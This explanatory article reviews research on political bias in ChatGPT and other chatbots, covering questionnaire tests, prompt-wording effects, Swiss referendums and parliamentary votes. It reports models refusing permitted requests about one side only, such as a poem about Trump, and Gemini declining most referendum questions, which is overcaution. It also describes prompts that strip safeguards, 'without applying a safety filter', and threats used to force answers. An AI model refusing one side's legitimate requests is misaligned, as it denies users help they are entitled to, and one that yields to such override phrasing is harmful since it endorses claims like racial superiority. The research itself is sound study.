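# Political bias in ChatGPT's answers, and whether it reflects how politics is discussed online

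## What political bias in a chatbot means and how it might arise

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from a very large collection of text and then produces text one word at a time. Researchers have asked ChatGPT political questions almost since its release, and most of them report that its answers lean left. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) found a dozen papers reporting a left lean in language models in general and none to the contrary. The issue has also become political, and President Trump has signed an order calling for neutral AI.

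The cause of the lean is less clear. One common explanation, the online-discourse hypothesis, is that the model reproduces patterns in the political writing it learned from, most of which comes from the internet. Testing this hypothesis first requires defining "bias" and the point from which to measure it.

### Four senses of bias

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, includes the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" as an example. The recommended reply first describes how higher taxes could fund healthcare, education and infrastructure, then describes the possible harms of discouraged investment, slower growth and capital flight, without taking a side.

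In the plainest sense, a chatbot shows political bias when it states a political stance, as ChatGPT has sometimes done. For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put about 30 political questions to OpenAI's model with a limit of 30 words per answer, and the model endorsed raising taxes on the wealthy. Three years earlier, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had allowed ChatGPT to answer only "Support" or "Not support". Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT supported the claim that higher taxes on people with high incomes would benefit society and rejected the opposite claim.

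A reply can also favour one side without giving any opinion. If it has three paragraphs on schools and hospitals and one sentence on investment, every statement may be correct, but the reader still learns mainly one side's case. This is slant, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists a form of it as "asymmetric coverage". Wording can also create slant. The Model Spec's recommended reply on taxes mostly states plainly what the money can do, but presents the economic harms as things that "opponents suggest". A strict reader could call that a slight slant to the left. OpenAI seems aware that the standard is hard to meet, since even the reference answers it wrote for its own bias test do not get a perfect score.

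Unequal help shows up only when someone compares two requests. Suppose one user wants a speech in favour of higher taxes on the rich and another wants a speech against them. If the first gets a finished speech and the second gets a few weak sentences with a disclaimer, the model has favoured one side, whatever it would say if asked about the tax directly. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks. Failures to do so equally can be hard to spot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. The judge sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, had not done what the user asked.

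The most direct form of political bias is refusing requests about only one side. In April 2023, Brookings researchers confirmed a claim circulating on Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about former President Trump. By early May it would write both. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) treat one-sided refusal as a bias of the whole system, because each refusal looks neutral on its own and the bias is visible only across many requests.

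OpenAI lists five kinds of political bias. Three correspond to a stated stance, slanted coverage and refusal. The other two are language that dismisses the user's political view and language that adopts and amplifies it. Unequal help is not a separate category because OpenAI's test scores each reply on its own.

These forms of bias need not occur together. A model could set out both sides of every question and still pick the left-wing option whenever someone made it choose. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right about what they measured. Neuman and colleagues would reserve the word "bias" for prejudiced or closed-minded judgement. They would call a preference for some ethical principles over others an epistemic difference, which is a normal part of debate. By their definition, favouring higher taxes would not make a model biased, but refusing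 to help people who disagree would.

### How OpenAI makes ChatGPT

A lean could enter at any of several stages, and the explanations differ mainly over which one matters most.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early predictions are close to random, but each exercise slightly adjusts the numbers inside it. After a very large number of exercises, "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations. The model learns to continue "Higher taxes on the wealthy would" in the same way, so its predictions depend on who has written about taxes, how often and in what terms.

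The text for this stage includes public webpages, forums, blogs and posts, and material from partner companies. OpenAI leaves out sites it knows are behind paywalls and filters out hate speech, adult content and spam, so the model learns from a selection of the internet. OpenAI reported that the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was 60% text from a general crawl of the web, 22% curated web content, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Later models may use a different mix.

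Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the question about taxes, it might produce an answer, a list of further exam questions or an angry comment thread. Assistant training, which researchers call post-training, turns the base model into a chatbot. OpenAI describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's answers and adjusts the model toward those that score well. This is called preference training when the scores represent what people or other models prefer. These scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which of two answers a rater would choose.

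Preference training can enlarge a small political preference among raters. Suppose they choose the more left-leaning of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the reward model then scores that answer about 0.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 55/45). Training to the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot can move from its starting point. If β is 0.1, two answers that started out equally likely end up with probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Real training stops short of the optimum and combines many kinds of score, so the example shows only that the mechanism exists.

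A company can also influence a finished model's answers through the product built around it, for example with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user writes anything. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to assume that some media information was biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that users complained of a renewed tilt to the right, and that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Complaints and a single reply are weak evidence of how large the effect was, but a company can change these instructions without retraining the model.

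Memory is another layer that can affect ChatGPT's answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that ChatGPT may recall where a user works from an earlier conversation and take it into account when that user asks how to vote. Web search adds text that the model finds when the user asks a question. OpenAI left search out of its bias test, reasoning that separate systems choose the sources. Many academic tests bypass these layers by using the API, which lets programmers query a model directly. Schaul also used the API, with his own system prompt, so his results describe the model that powers ChatGPT more than the app.

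### The problem of the reference point

An answer is left-leaning only relative to some reference point, such as public opinion. In Schaul's test, OpenAI's model argued against the death penalty. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,554 US adults in July 2026 for *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026), and found that 66% were in favour and 32% opposed. By that measure, the model is clearly to the left of the typical American.

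However, public opinion is a less certain benchmark than it looks. Gallup put support for the death penalty at 52% in October 2025, a five-decade low, and below half among adults under 55, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025*. Compared with the views of those younger adults, the same answer is close to the middle. The results also depend on the polling method. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* (2026) shows that support in September 2019 was 65% in Pew's online panel and 55% by telephone.

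Comparing the model with legislators and governments gives other results. The model is far to the left of the Trump administration and some American states, which want to use the death penalty more widely. Its answer is unremarkable among most European legislators, since no member state of the European Union has the penalty. A global standard would depend on whether one counts countries or people, because most countries no longer execute anyone, but the three most populous, India, China and the United States, all retain the punishment.

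Expert opinion helps with only part of the question. Criminologists can study whether executions deter murder or how often courts convict the innocent, but no study can establish what a murderer deserves. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher whose questions Schaul borrowed, says most political questions require people to add their values to the facts.

The arguments in a reply can also be more or less widely accepted than its conclusion. In Pew Research Center's survey, 73% of Americans agreed that there is some risk of executing an innocent person. A reply that opposes the death penalty for that reason would start from a premise most Americans accept, even though most of them reject its conclusion. Americans are almost evenly split, 49% to 48%, on another common argument, that courts are more likely to sentence Black people than White people to death for similar crimes.

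Even a fixed scale can mislead if it records only which party a model is closer to. *IssueBench* (2025), a large test of political slant in writing assistance, placed models and American voters on the same scale for 20 issues. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on all but three. On 10 of the issues, though, they were more extreme than the voters of either party, usually in the progressive direction. Knowing only which party was closer would not reveal this.

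Fisher and colleagues argue that a model cannot avoid political bias by taking moderate positions, because a moderate view is also a political position. They add that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and that giving every side equal room can make a poorly supported claim look respectable. They conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree and that developers can only approximate it. Under the Model Spec, a model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and to the evidence for it. Those two standards can conflict, and the rule does not specify whose acceptance counts. On the death penalty, for example, the space given to each side would depend on whether acceptance was judged by American or European opinion.

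### Three versions of the online-discourse hypothesis

People who blame the internet for ChatGPT's politics may have any of three mechanisms in mind.

The simplest explanation is that the training text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning writing, and the model repeats the more common view. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives some support for the first part. It examined collections of training documents that are open to inspection. On average, about 5% of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, and across all the datasets left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly three to one. But this imbalance may not explain the model's answers, because a good predictor of text learns to continue a conservative column conservatively and a socialist pamphlet as a socialist would. Document counts don't show which of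 these viewpoints the assistant will adopt when someone asks it a neutral question.

A second possible mechanism is that ChatGPT picks up the politics of the writers whose style it imitates. Its answers are usually fluent, courteous and careful to give reasons, much like a reference work or a policy report. Neuman and colleagues suggest that the books, articles and websites in training data come disproportionately from urban, college-educated and Western writers, whose moral language stresses individual rights, inclusion and the reduction of harm. If people who write in ChatGPT's usual style tend to lean left, its answers may lean left too, even if the training data as a whole were evenly divided politically.

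The remaining mechanism is bundling. People who argue online for higher taxes on the rich often also want stricter gun laws and legal abortion, and they defend all of these positions in a recognisable vocabulary. The positions don't logically depend on one another, but a model trained on such text learns which positions and words usually occur together, so a cue on one issue can affect its answers on others. ChatGPT's one-word answers in the Brookings test fit this pattern. It supported abortion rights, single-payer healthcare, a ban on the sale of semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on high incomes, and it agreed that undocumented immigrants benefit American society. Bundling would explain why a model takes the same political side across issues, but the fact that this side is the left would need another explanation.

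### Rival explanations

Many observers attribute that push to assistant training. The Brookings researchers thought human feedback might be a much more significant source of bias than the training text, and they quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the raters' bias made him most nervous. Suyash Fulay of MIT and colleagues looked for the effect by having three openly available reward models score more than 13,000 political statements. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the models gave left-leaning statements higher scores and that the team suspected the subjective judgements in the human ratings. Neuman and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning generally increased the liberal lean.

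Another view is that the lean follows facts or expert consensus. On this view, a model that gives weight to well-supported claims would more often take positions that the left, in a given country, happens to hold. Fulay's team trained further reward models on factual and scientific datasets, after removing the small amount of explicit political content, and the new models still gave higher scores to liberal statements. The experiment does not show whether this is because the facts favor liberal positions, the datasets were less objective than they seemed, or the underlying language models already associated truth with one side.

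Political bias may also come from the helpful, harmless character that companies want a chatbot to have. Neuman and colleagues asked seven models to rank five moral principles, and all seven put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals mainly stress care and fairness, while conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do. Neuman and colleagues reason that care and fairness are the least likely to provoke a backlash and so the safest for a company to reward. They add that the main theories of academic ethics favour universal principles of the same kind. Luca Rettenberger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology similarly suggests that companies train models to be uncontroversial, and that right-leaning views are often more contentious. If this explanation is right, the raters' own politics hardly matter, because a conservative rater who rewards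 gentle, inoffensive answers would push the model in the same direction as a liberal one.

The last rival explanation is that part of the lean comes from how it is measured. The Brookings team found that ChatGPT would not support the claim that a universal basic income was good policy, or the claim that it was bad policy. Anyone who had asked only one of the two questions would have wrongly recorded a political view. Apparent centrism may also be misleading. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes that the smallest models often score near the centre of a political questionnaire because their answers depend only weakly on what the statements mean. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) criticises such questionnaires because experts choose a few dozen statements and small changes of wording can alter the answers. It instead uses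 thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments.

Barmettler (2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, after giving models both a Swiss policy questionnaire and real Swiss referendum proposals. The models' questionnaire answers leaned left, but on the referendums that pattern disappeared and they agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. Two models voted no on more than four-fifths of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a position between left and right.

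Several of these explanations could be true at once. They predict different things about base models, the training text, answers to questions in other languages, and the effects of changing the prompt.

| Explanation | Base models | Corpora | Other languages | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online discourse: volume | Already lean left | More left-leaning text, issue by issue | Lean follows the text in each language | Lean survives rewording |
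| Online discourse: educated writer | Lean left when continuing expert prose | Educated writing leans left, whatever the total | Lean follows each language's educated writers | Lean shifts with the voice requested |
| Online discourse: bundling | Answers on separate issues move together | Same positions recur together | Bundles differ between countries | A cue on one issue shifts others |
| Assistant training | Little lean | Lean sits in ratings and example answers | Similar lean across languages | Lean persists in ordinary chat use |
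| Facts or expert consensus | Lean grows with knowledge | Lean is strongest in reliable sources | Same answers on factual matters | Lean fades on pure questions of value |
| Helpful, harmless persona | Lean appears when the prompt sets up an assistant | Political mix matters little | Similar lean wherever the persona holds | A different role weakens it |
| Measurement | No stable lean | No clear match with answers | Translation alone moves the score | Format and wording move or reverse the score |

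Some of the explanations in the table are hard to tell apart. A lean that appears only after assistant training could come from the raters' politics or from the helpful persona, and separating the two would require changing the raters while keeping the assistant's job the same. A base model that already leans left could reflect either the volume of left-leaning text or expert consensus. Questions that evidence cannot answer, such as what a murderer deserves, are useful for telling those two apart.

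## Questionnaires, forced choices and votes on real proposals

Much of the early evidence that ChatGPT leans left comes from questionnaires written for people. Researchers have most often used the Political Compass, a free online test with 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". For each statement, the respondent picks strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test returns one score for economic views, from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and one for social views, from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

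### How answers become coordinates

The website keeps its scoring rule secret, so researchers inferred it for *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a formula to the coordinates that came back. The formula predicts the website's scores almost exactly. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Eighteen statements count only toward the economic coordinate, 43 count only toward the social one, and one counts toward neither. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, or the social coordinate by 0.47.

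As a simplified example, suppose all 18 economic statements carry the average weight and the four answers are evenly spaced. A strong left-wing answer is then worth −0.555 and a mild one −0.185, while right-wing answers are worth +0.185 and +0.555. Someone who mildly takes the left-wing side on 12 statements and the right-wing side on 6 gets an economic coordinate of 12 × (−0.185) + 6 × 0.185, or about −1.1. If the same person takes the same sides but answers "strongly" each time, the coordinate triples to about −3.3.

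Careless answers can also produce a political position. Random guesses average out to the centre, (0, 0), over many attempts, but a single attempt typically lands about two points away on the economic axis and just over one on the social axis. Giving the same answer every time skews the social score more, because agreeing moves it in one direction on 31 of the 43 social statements and in the other on only 12. Someone who always picked "strongly disagree" would land 4.36 points from the centre on that axis.

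The point (0, 0) is where left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out under this scoring rule, not the average position of any electorate. The test has been online since 2001, and its statements and weights seem to have changed little, while public opinion on some of its subjects has changed considerably. For example, one statement supports allowing same-sex couples to adopt. In a country where most people now agree, the typical voter scores as libertarian on that item. The choice of statements also affects the score, and even agreeing that astrology "accurately explains many things" changes a coordinate. A score of −3 therefore places a model to the left of the questionnaire's midpoint but doesn't measure its distance from actual voters.

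*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT's political answers with those of people in a European survey. ChatGPT first placed itself on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), then answered 16 questions on the environment, civil rights, inequality and the size of government. The people surveyed had also stated their political position, and ChatGPT's answers resembled those of people further left than the position it had given itself.

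### The first tests of ChatGPT

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) reported in *The political ideology of conversational AI* that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian" orientation, barely a month after its public release. They first used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that shows voters which parties share their views. They gave ChatGPT the site's 38 statements for the 2021 federal election and told it to answer agree, disagree or neutral. Its answers matched the Greens' positions most closely, at 72.4%, followed by the Socialists' at 67.1%. The match with the Nationalists was 38.2%. The green party was also the closest match on a similar Dutch website, and ChatGPT's results on the Political Compass were left-libertarian.

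Hartmann and colleagues then repeated the German test with the statements in reverse order, in more formal language, in negated form and in translation. The Greens came first or tied for first every time, but their score was less stable than their ranking. Asking the same questions again in the same order reduced it to 65.8%. The study used 130 distinct statements, and its headline figure of 630 includes all these repeats.

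One of the study's comparisons exaggerates ChatGPT's distance from German voters. The researchers converted ChatGPT's match with each party into something like a vote share by dividing it by the total for all six parties. By that measure, ChatGPT favoured the Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the electorate did. Most of that gap comes from the conversion, because a respondent who agreed equally with every party would get a share of 16.7% for each one, and so would also seem about 11 points more socialist than the electorate.

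### Comparing ChatGPT with its own partisans

The best-known early study tried to avoid relying on the Political Compass's arbitrary centre. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, asked the model to answer the test's 62 statements as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They reasoned that an unbiased model's default answers should not follow either partisan's answers.

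Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, they collected 100 rounds of answers and shuffled the statements each time. They scored each answer from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They then applied a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much an average might vary by chance. It draws a new sample from the 100 answers, with some answers appearing more than once and others not at all, and takes the average. The researchers did this 1,000 times for each statement. Finally, they fitted a line through the 62 averages:

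default answer = β₀ + β₁ × partisan answer + error

The correlation between the default answers and the average Democrat's was 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The correlation with the average Republican's was −0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Motoki and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to answer as a radical Democrat and as a radical Republican. The default answers still correlated strongly with the radical Democrat's (0.94) and were close to the opposite of the radical Republican's (−0.86). The correlation was 0.97 with a supporter of President Lula in a version for Brazil, and 0.98 with a Labour supporter in a version for the United Kingdom.

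The researchers ran a placebo test to see whether the party labels alone could produce these results. They had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral questions, which they checked by hand. On those questions, the default answers correlated strongly with both partisans' answers, as expected if the earlier difference came from politics.

A high correlation means that two sets of answers rise and fall together, but it does not measure how strong the lean is. If the Democrat answered 3 and 0 where the default answered 2 and 1, the correlation would still be perfect. Repeating the questions a hundred times reduces the effect of chance, but it does not remove any distortion caused by the wording of the request.

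Critics made the wording one of their main targets. Soon after the study appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that did not power ChatGPT. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT directly, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 directly. The GPT-3.5 version, which most people used at the time, declined on 33 and answered 24. When they made the models choose from the listed options, both answered about 80% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such forced choices matter little in practice because users rarely talk to chatbots this way.

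An update to the article describes a more damaging problem found by another critic, Colin Fraser. The original prompt asked for the model's own choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice on a single line, in that order. When Fraser put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "own" answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. The prompt also contained dozens of statements, and after a while the model seemed to give the same answer to all of them. The placebo test could not have caught the order effect, because on neutral questions the Democrat and the Republican give similar answers whichever comes first.

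Later studies show that the direction of the result does not depend on an outdated model. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave the Political Compass to both versions, and both consistently came out left-libertarian. Hartmann and colleagues had also typed their questions into ChatGPT itself. But the objection to forced choice applies to these studies too, and because of the order effect, the correlation of 0.96 is only weak evidence of how closely ChatGPT resembled a Democrat.

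### What happens when the wording changes

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, ten used forced choice, and only three checked whether changing the prompts altered the results. Most placed GPT-3.5 on the libertarian left, but the coordinates ranged from about (−7, −5) to (0, −4). One study that translated the test into Bangla placed it at (2, 3), on the authoritarian right.

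They then ran their own experiments on ten models. The first experiment listed the four options without telling the model that it had to pick one. Three of the four OpenAI models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. In a sample of invalid replies from all ten models, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion in 95% of cases, argued both sides in 63%, and refused to answer at all in only 6%. Most of what a forced-choice test suppresses is therefore an attempt at balance, which a questionnaire with no neutral option cannot record.

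The researchers next demanded an answer in increasingly strong terms, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave at least 81% valid answers under every version, while GPT-4 gave almost none. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt included a threat. Two models with the same underlying tendencies could therefore receive different coordinates, or none, because they differ in how readily they follow this kind of instruction.

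Small changes of wording also had large effects. GPT-3.5's coordinates were (−1.5, −1.9) when it was asked how it "perceives" a statement, and (−3.2, −4.4) when it was told to "state your opinion". Those points are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the Political Compass website's chart for 2020. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Even so, every rewording left GPT-3.5 on the libertarian left.

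In the last experiment, the models wrote free text, such as a blog post or a reply to a reporter, and were still told to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and never switched the other way. Röttger and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were toward the right, and 85% of those on social statements were toward the libertarian side. A general tendency to disagree in free text may explain this more than political views do. Most of the social statements endorse authority or tradition, so disagreeing with them produces a more libertarian score. On economics, if a model had agreed mainly with left-wing statements, most of its switches to disagreement would be toward the right.

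Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should make claims about a model's behaviour in a particular setting, not about its politics in general. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to the Political Compass. It accepts that the test misses much of what a model would write freely, but defends it as a practical way to compare many models. It also cites *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), in which David Rozado gave 11 different tests to 24 chatbots, as evidence that the direction of the lean is consistent across tests. The two positions are compatible, since a test can rank models reliably even if each model's absolute position changes with the wording. Barmettler cites a 2026 audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%.

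### Stability and model size

One way to reduce the effect of a single wording on the coordinates is to average over many. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested four models from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, all openly available. It tested each model with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other features. Half of the combinations reversed the order of the answers, so that a preference for the first or last option would cancel out. The researchers also measured the probability each model gave to each option, so the results did not depend on which answer it happened to produce.

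The larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but it did not give the models a different political profile in each of the 14 languages. The instructions and answer labels also had clear effects. On this evidence, a half-point difference between two published scores may mean nothing, but a lean of several points that persists across all the variations is a real pattern in the answers.

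Some settings changed the position more sharply. One version of the instructions told the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". In conversations, this raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale. It also raised agreement with claims about the advantages of one-party states and the accuracy of astrology. The three claims have little in common politically, so the instruction seems mainly to have made the models more willing to agree.

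Larger models tend to score further to the left. Exler and colleagues stated this finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Large means left*, which Barmettler cites in his study of Swiss votes. The results in *Navigating the digital spectrum* suggest that this may be because the smallest models don't respond to the content of the statements, rather than because larger models have stronger left-wing views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* measured how often a model's most likely answer pointed left on economic statements, where chance would produce 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% even when told to answer as a Marxist or a free-marketeer, so it was not responding to the content. The largest Gemma model scored 71% and the largest Qwen model 67%, the same split as the 12 statements out of 18 in the worked example above.

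At least part of the apparent shift to the left therefore comes from models answering less randomly. This does not explain why the larger models, once they respond to the content, take left-wing positions more often than right-wing ones. The pattern may also not be universal, since Barmettler cites a study by Peng and colleagues (2026) in which a model's size did not predict its position.

Scores near the centre need the same caution in large models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a moderate average often hides strong positions on different issues that cancel out. In its analysis of political conversations, xAI's Grok looked moderate overall because it was conservative on security and liberal on social justice. Telling a model to be moderate can also bring its score toward zero, as in the worked example, by making its answers milder while hardly changing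 which side they fall on. When told to answer as a centrist, the largest Gemma model gave fewer "strongly" answers on economic statements (21%, down from 61%), but 64% of its answers still pointed left.

### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

All of these tests use general statements. Barmettler chose Switzerland to check whether the answers carry over to real decisions, because its citizens vote on national proposals several times a year and its parties publish a recommendation on each one.

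The first half of the study used Smartvote, a 75-question policy test that Swiss candidates fill in before elections. Barmettler gave it to 72 models, kept the 66 that answered enough questions, and compared them with 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The comparison left out eight questions about dividing up a budget. The legislators' answers define the political map, which gives the test a reference point that the Political Compass lacks. The test also gives the models arguments for and against each proposal.

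To measure agreement, Barmettler scored the four possible answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100, and penalised the square of the difference between the model and the party:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" (75) and a party answers "yes" (100), the difference is 25 and the agreement on that question is about 94%. "Rather yes" and "rather no" still count as 75% agreement, although they are on opposite sides. A cautious model can therefore agree fairly well with every party, so the differences between its scores for the parties are more informative than how high the scores are.

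The models' agreement with the parties tended to fall from left to right. For each of eight leading models, Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated a rank correlation between their position and the model's agreement with them. The average was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. All 66 models were in a small area of the map to the left of the average legislator, closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. Their spread along the main left-right dimension was smaller than the spread within four of the six parties. Chinese and Western models did not differ significantly.

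The second half used 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, received text from the official voter booklets and had to answer yes or no. The main version of the test used only the short summary of each proposal, in German. Google's Gemini refused 98% of the questions in that version, which left eight models to analyse.

On the referendums, the average rank correlation was +0.34, but five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party. A rank correlation describes such a peak in the middle poorly, so the figure does not mean that the models had moved to the right. On Smartvote, the models had been 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party, while on the referendums they were 22 points closer to the Centre party. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referendums,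 although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

Agreement with the left falls partly because a yes/no vote gives no partial credit for mild disagreement, but that cannot explain why the order of the parties changed. Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but answer more cautiously when a proposal has specific drawbacks. Left-wing parties more often recommend changing the law, so a cautious model will agree with them less.

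Two models voted no on more than four-fifths of the 48 proposals, and both fit this explanation very well. Grok voted yes on 3 and the French company Mistral's model on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote. Mistral's model rejected 78% and 88%. Anyone who looked only at the progressive proposals would have called both models conservative.

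GPT-5.4 voted yes 48% of the time, so it had no general preference for the status quo. Its votes matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. No ordinary voter does that well, and the simplest explanation is that the model had read the results during training. Barmettler tested for this by comparing referendums before and after a model's release. Agreement with the outcome fell from 80% to 75% for one model and from 75% to 62.5% for another, and neither drop was statistically significant. But each comparison included only eight later referendums, and neither model was GPT-5.4.

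Barmettler also argues that knowing the results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But parties near the centre tend to be on the winning side of Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results from memory would agree with them most. Caution may therefore explain the peak in the centre for some models, and memory for others. Not every model changed, since Anthropic's Claude was closest to the Green Liberals on both tests.

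Each proposal was available in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language that about 60,000 people speak regularly. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, Claude on 94%, Meta's Llama on 58% and Mistral's model on 50%. Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused so many of the Romansh questions that the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. If the refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would be around 48%.

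Barmettler found no significant match between the proposals on which the models' German and French answers differed and those on which German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss voted differently. A match would be expected if the models had absorbed the politics of each language community. The result is weak evidence against the simplest version of the online-discourse hypothesis, in which a model's political lean follows the text in each language. However, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest connection, and most German and French text online comes from outside Switzerland.

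Language and text length also affected whether the models answered. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 98% for the short German text to 54% for the short Romansh text, and to 13% when the prompt included the full booklet. Grok refused more often with longer texts in German and French. The refusal rate from one version of a test can therefore be as misleading as a single coordinate.

### Votes in three parliaments

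A second study of real proposals reached a different result. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. In all three countries, the models' votes were closest to those of left-wing, green and social democratic parties and furthest from those of conservative and far-right ones. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI has used in ChatGPT. Rewording the instructions changed some of the smaller models' votes, but the OpenAI models' votes were stable and the overall pattern remained.

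The study also placed the language models on a map of party positions from a survey of political scientists. It used a statistical model that had learned to relate each party's votes to its place on the map. The Dutch results look less left-wing by this method. The language models were around the middle of the economic scale, and on social issues they were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties than to the progressive parties with which they often voted. One possible reason is that a language model that sometimes votes with the left and sometimes with the right ends up in the middle of such a map. The same votes can therefore be described as "left-wing" or "centrist", depending on how they are summarised.

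Another experiment kept each motion the same and changed only the party named as its proposer. If a model supported 60 of 100 motions with no party named and 52 when the same motions were attributed to a right-wing party, its bias score for that party would be −8. Most models had their clearest negative scores for conservative and far-right parties. GPT-4o mini had negative scores for right-wing parties in all three countries, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's were clearest for the Dutch Party for Freedom and Spain's Vox. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2, which became more supportive when the prompt named almost any party. These results do not conflict with those from the Swiss referendums, since a model could take centrist positions on policy and still support a motion less when a particular party is named.

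The voting results are harder to reconcile. Both studies used real proposals and forced the models to choose, but they differed in most other ways.

| | Swiss referendums | Parliamentary motions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight leading models from 2025 and 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and small open models |
| Text in the main test | Official summary of the proposal | Only the clause that requests action |
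| Benchmark | Party recommendations on 48 proposals | Party votes on 15,765 motions |
| Public knowledge of results | News media report them widely | Most motions get little coverage |
| Closest parties | Centre and centre-right | Left, green and social democratic |

The most important difference may be the text the models were given. The parliamentary study removed the preamble and the reasons from each motion because persuasive language could influence the answer. The remaining text is often a short request for government action, which resembles a questionnaire statement more than a referendum proposal. If models lean left on principles and become cautious about details, as Barmettler suggests, these short requests should produce left-leaning answers even though they come from a real parliament. However, the Swiss models gave the same answer 81% to 96% of the time whether they saw the summary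 or the complete booklet, which counts against this explanation because adding detail changed few votes.

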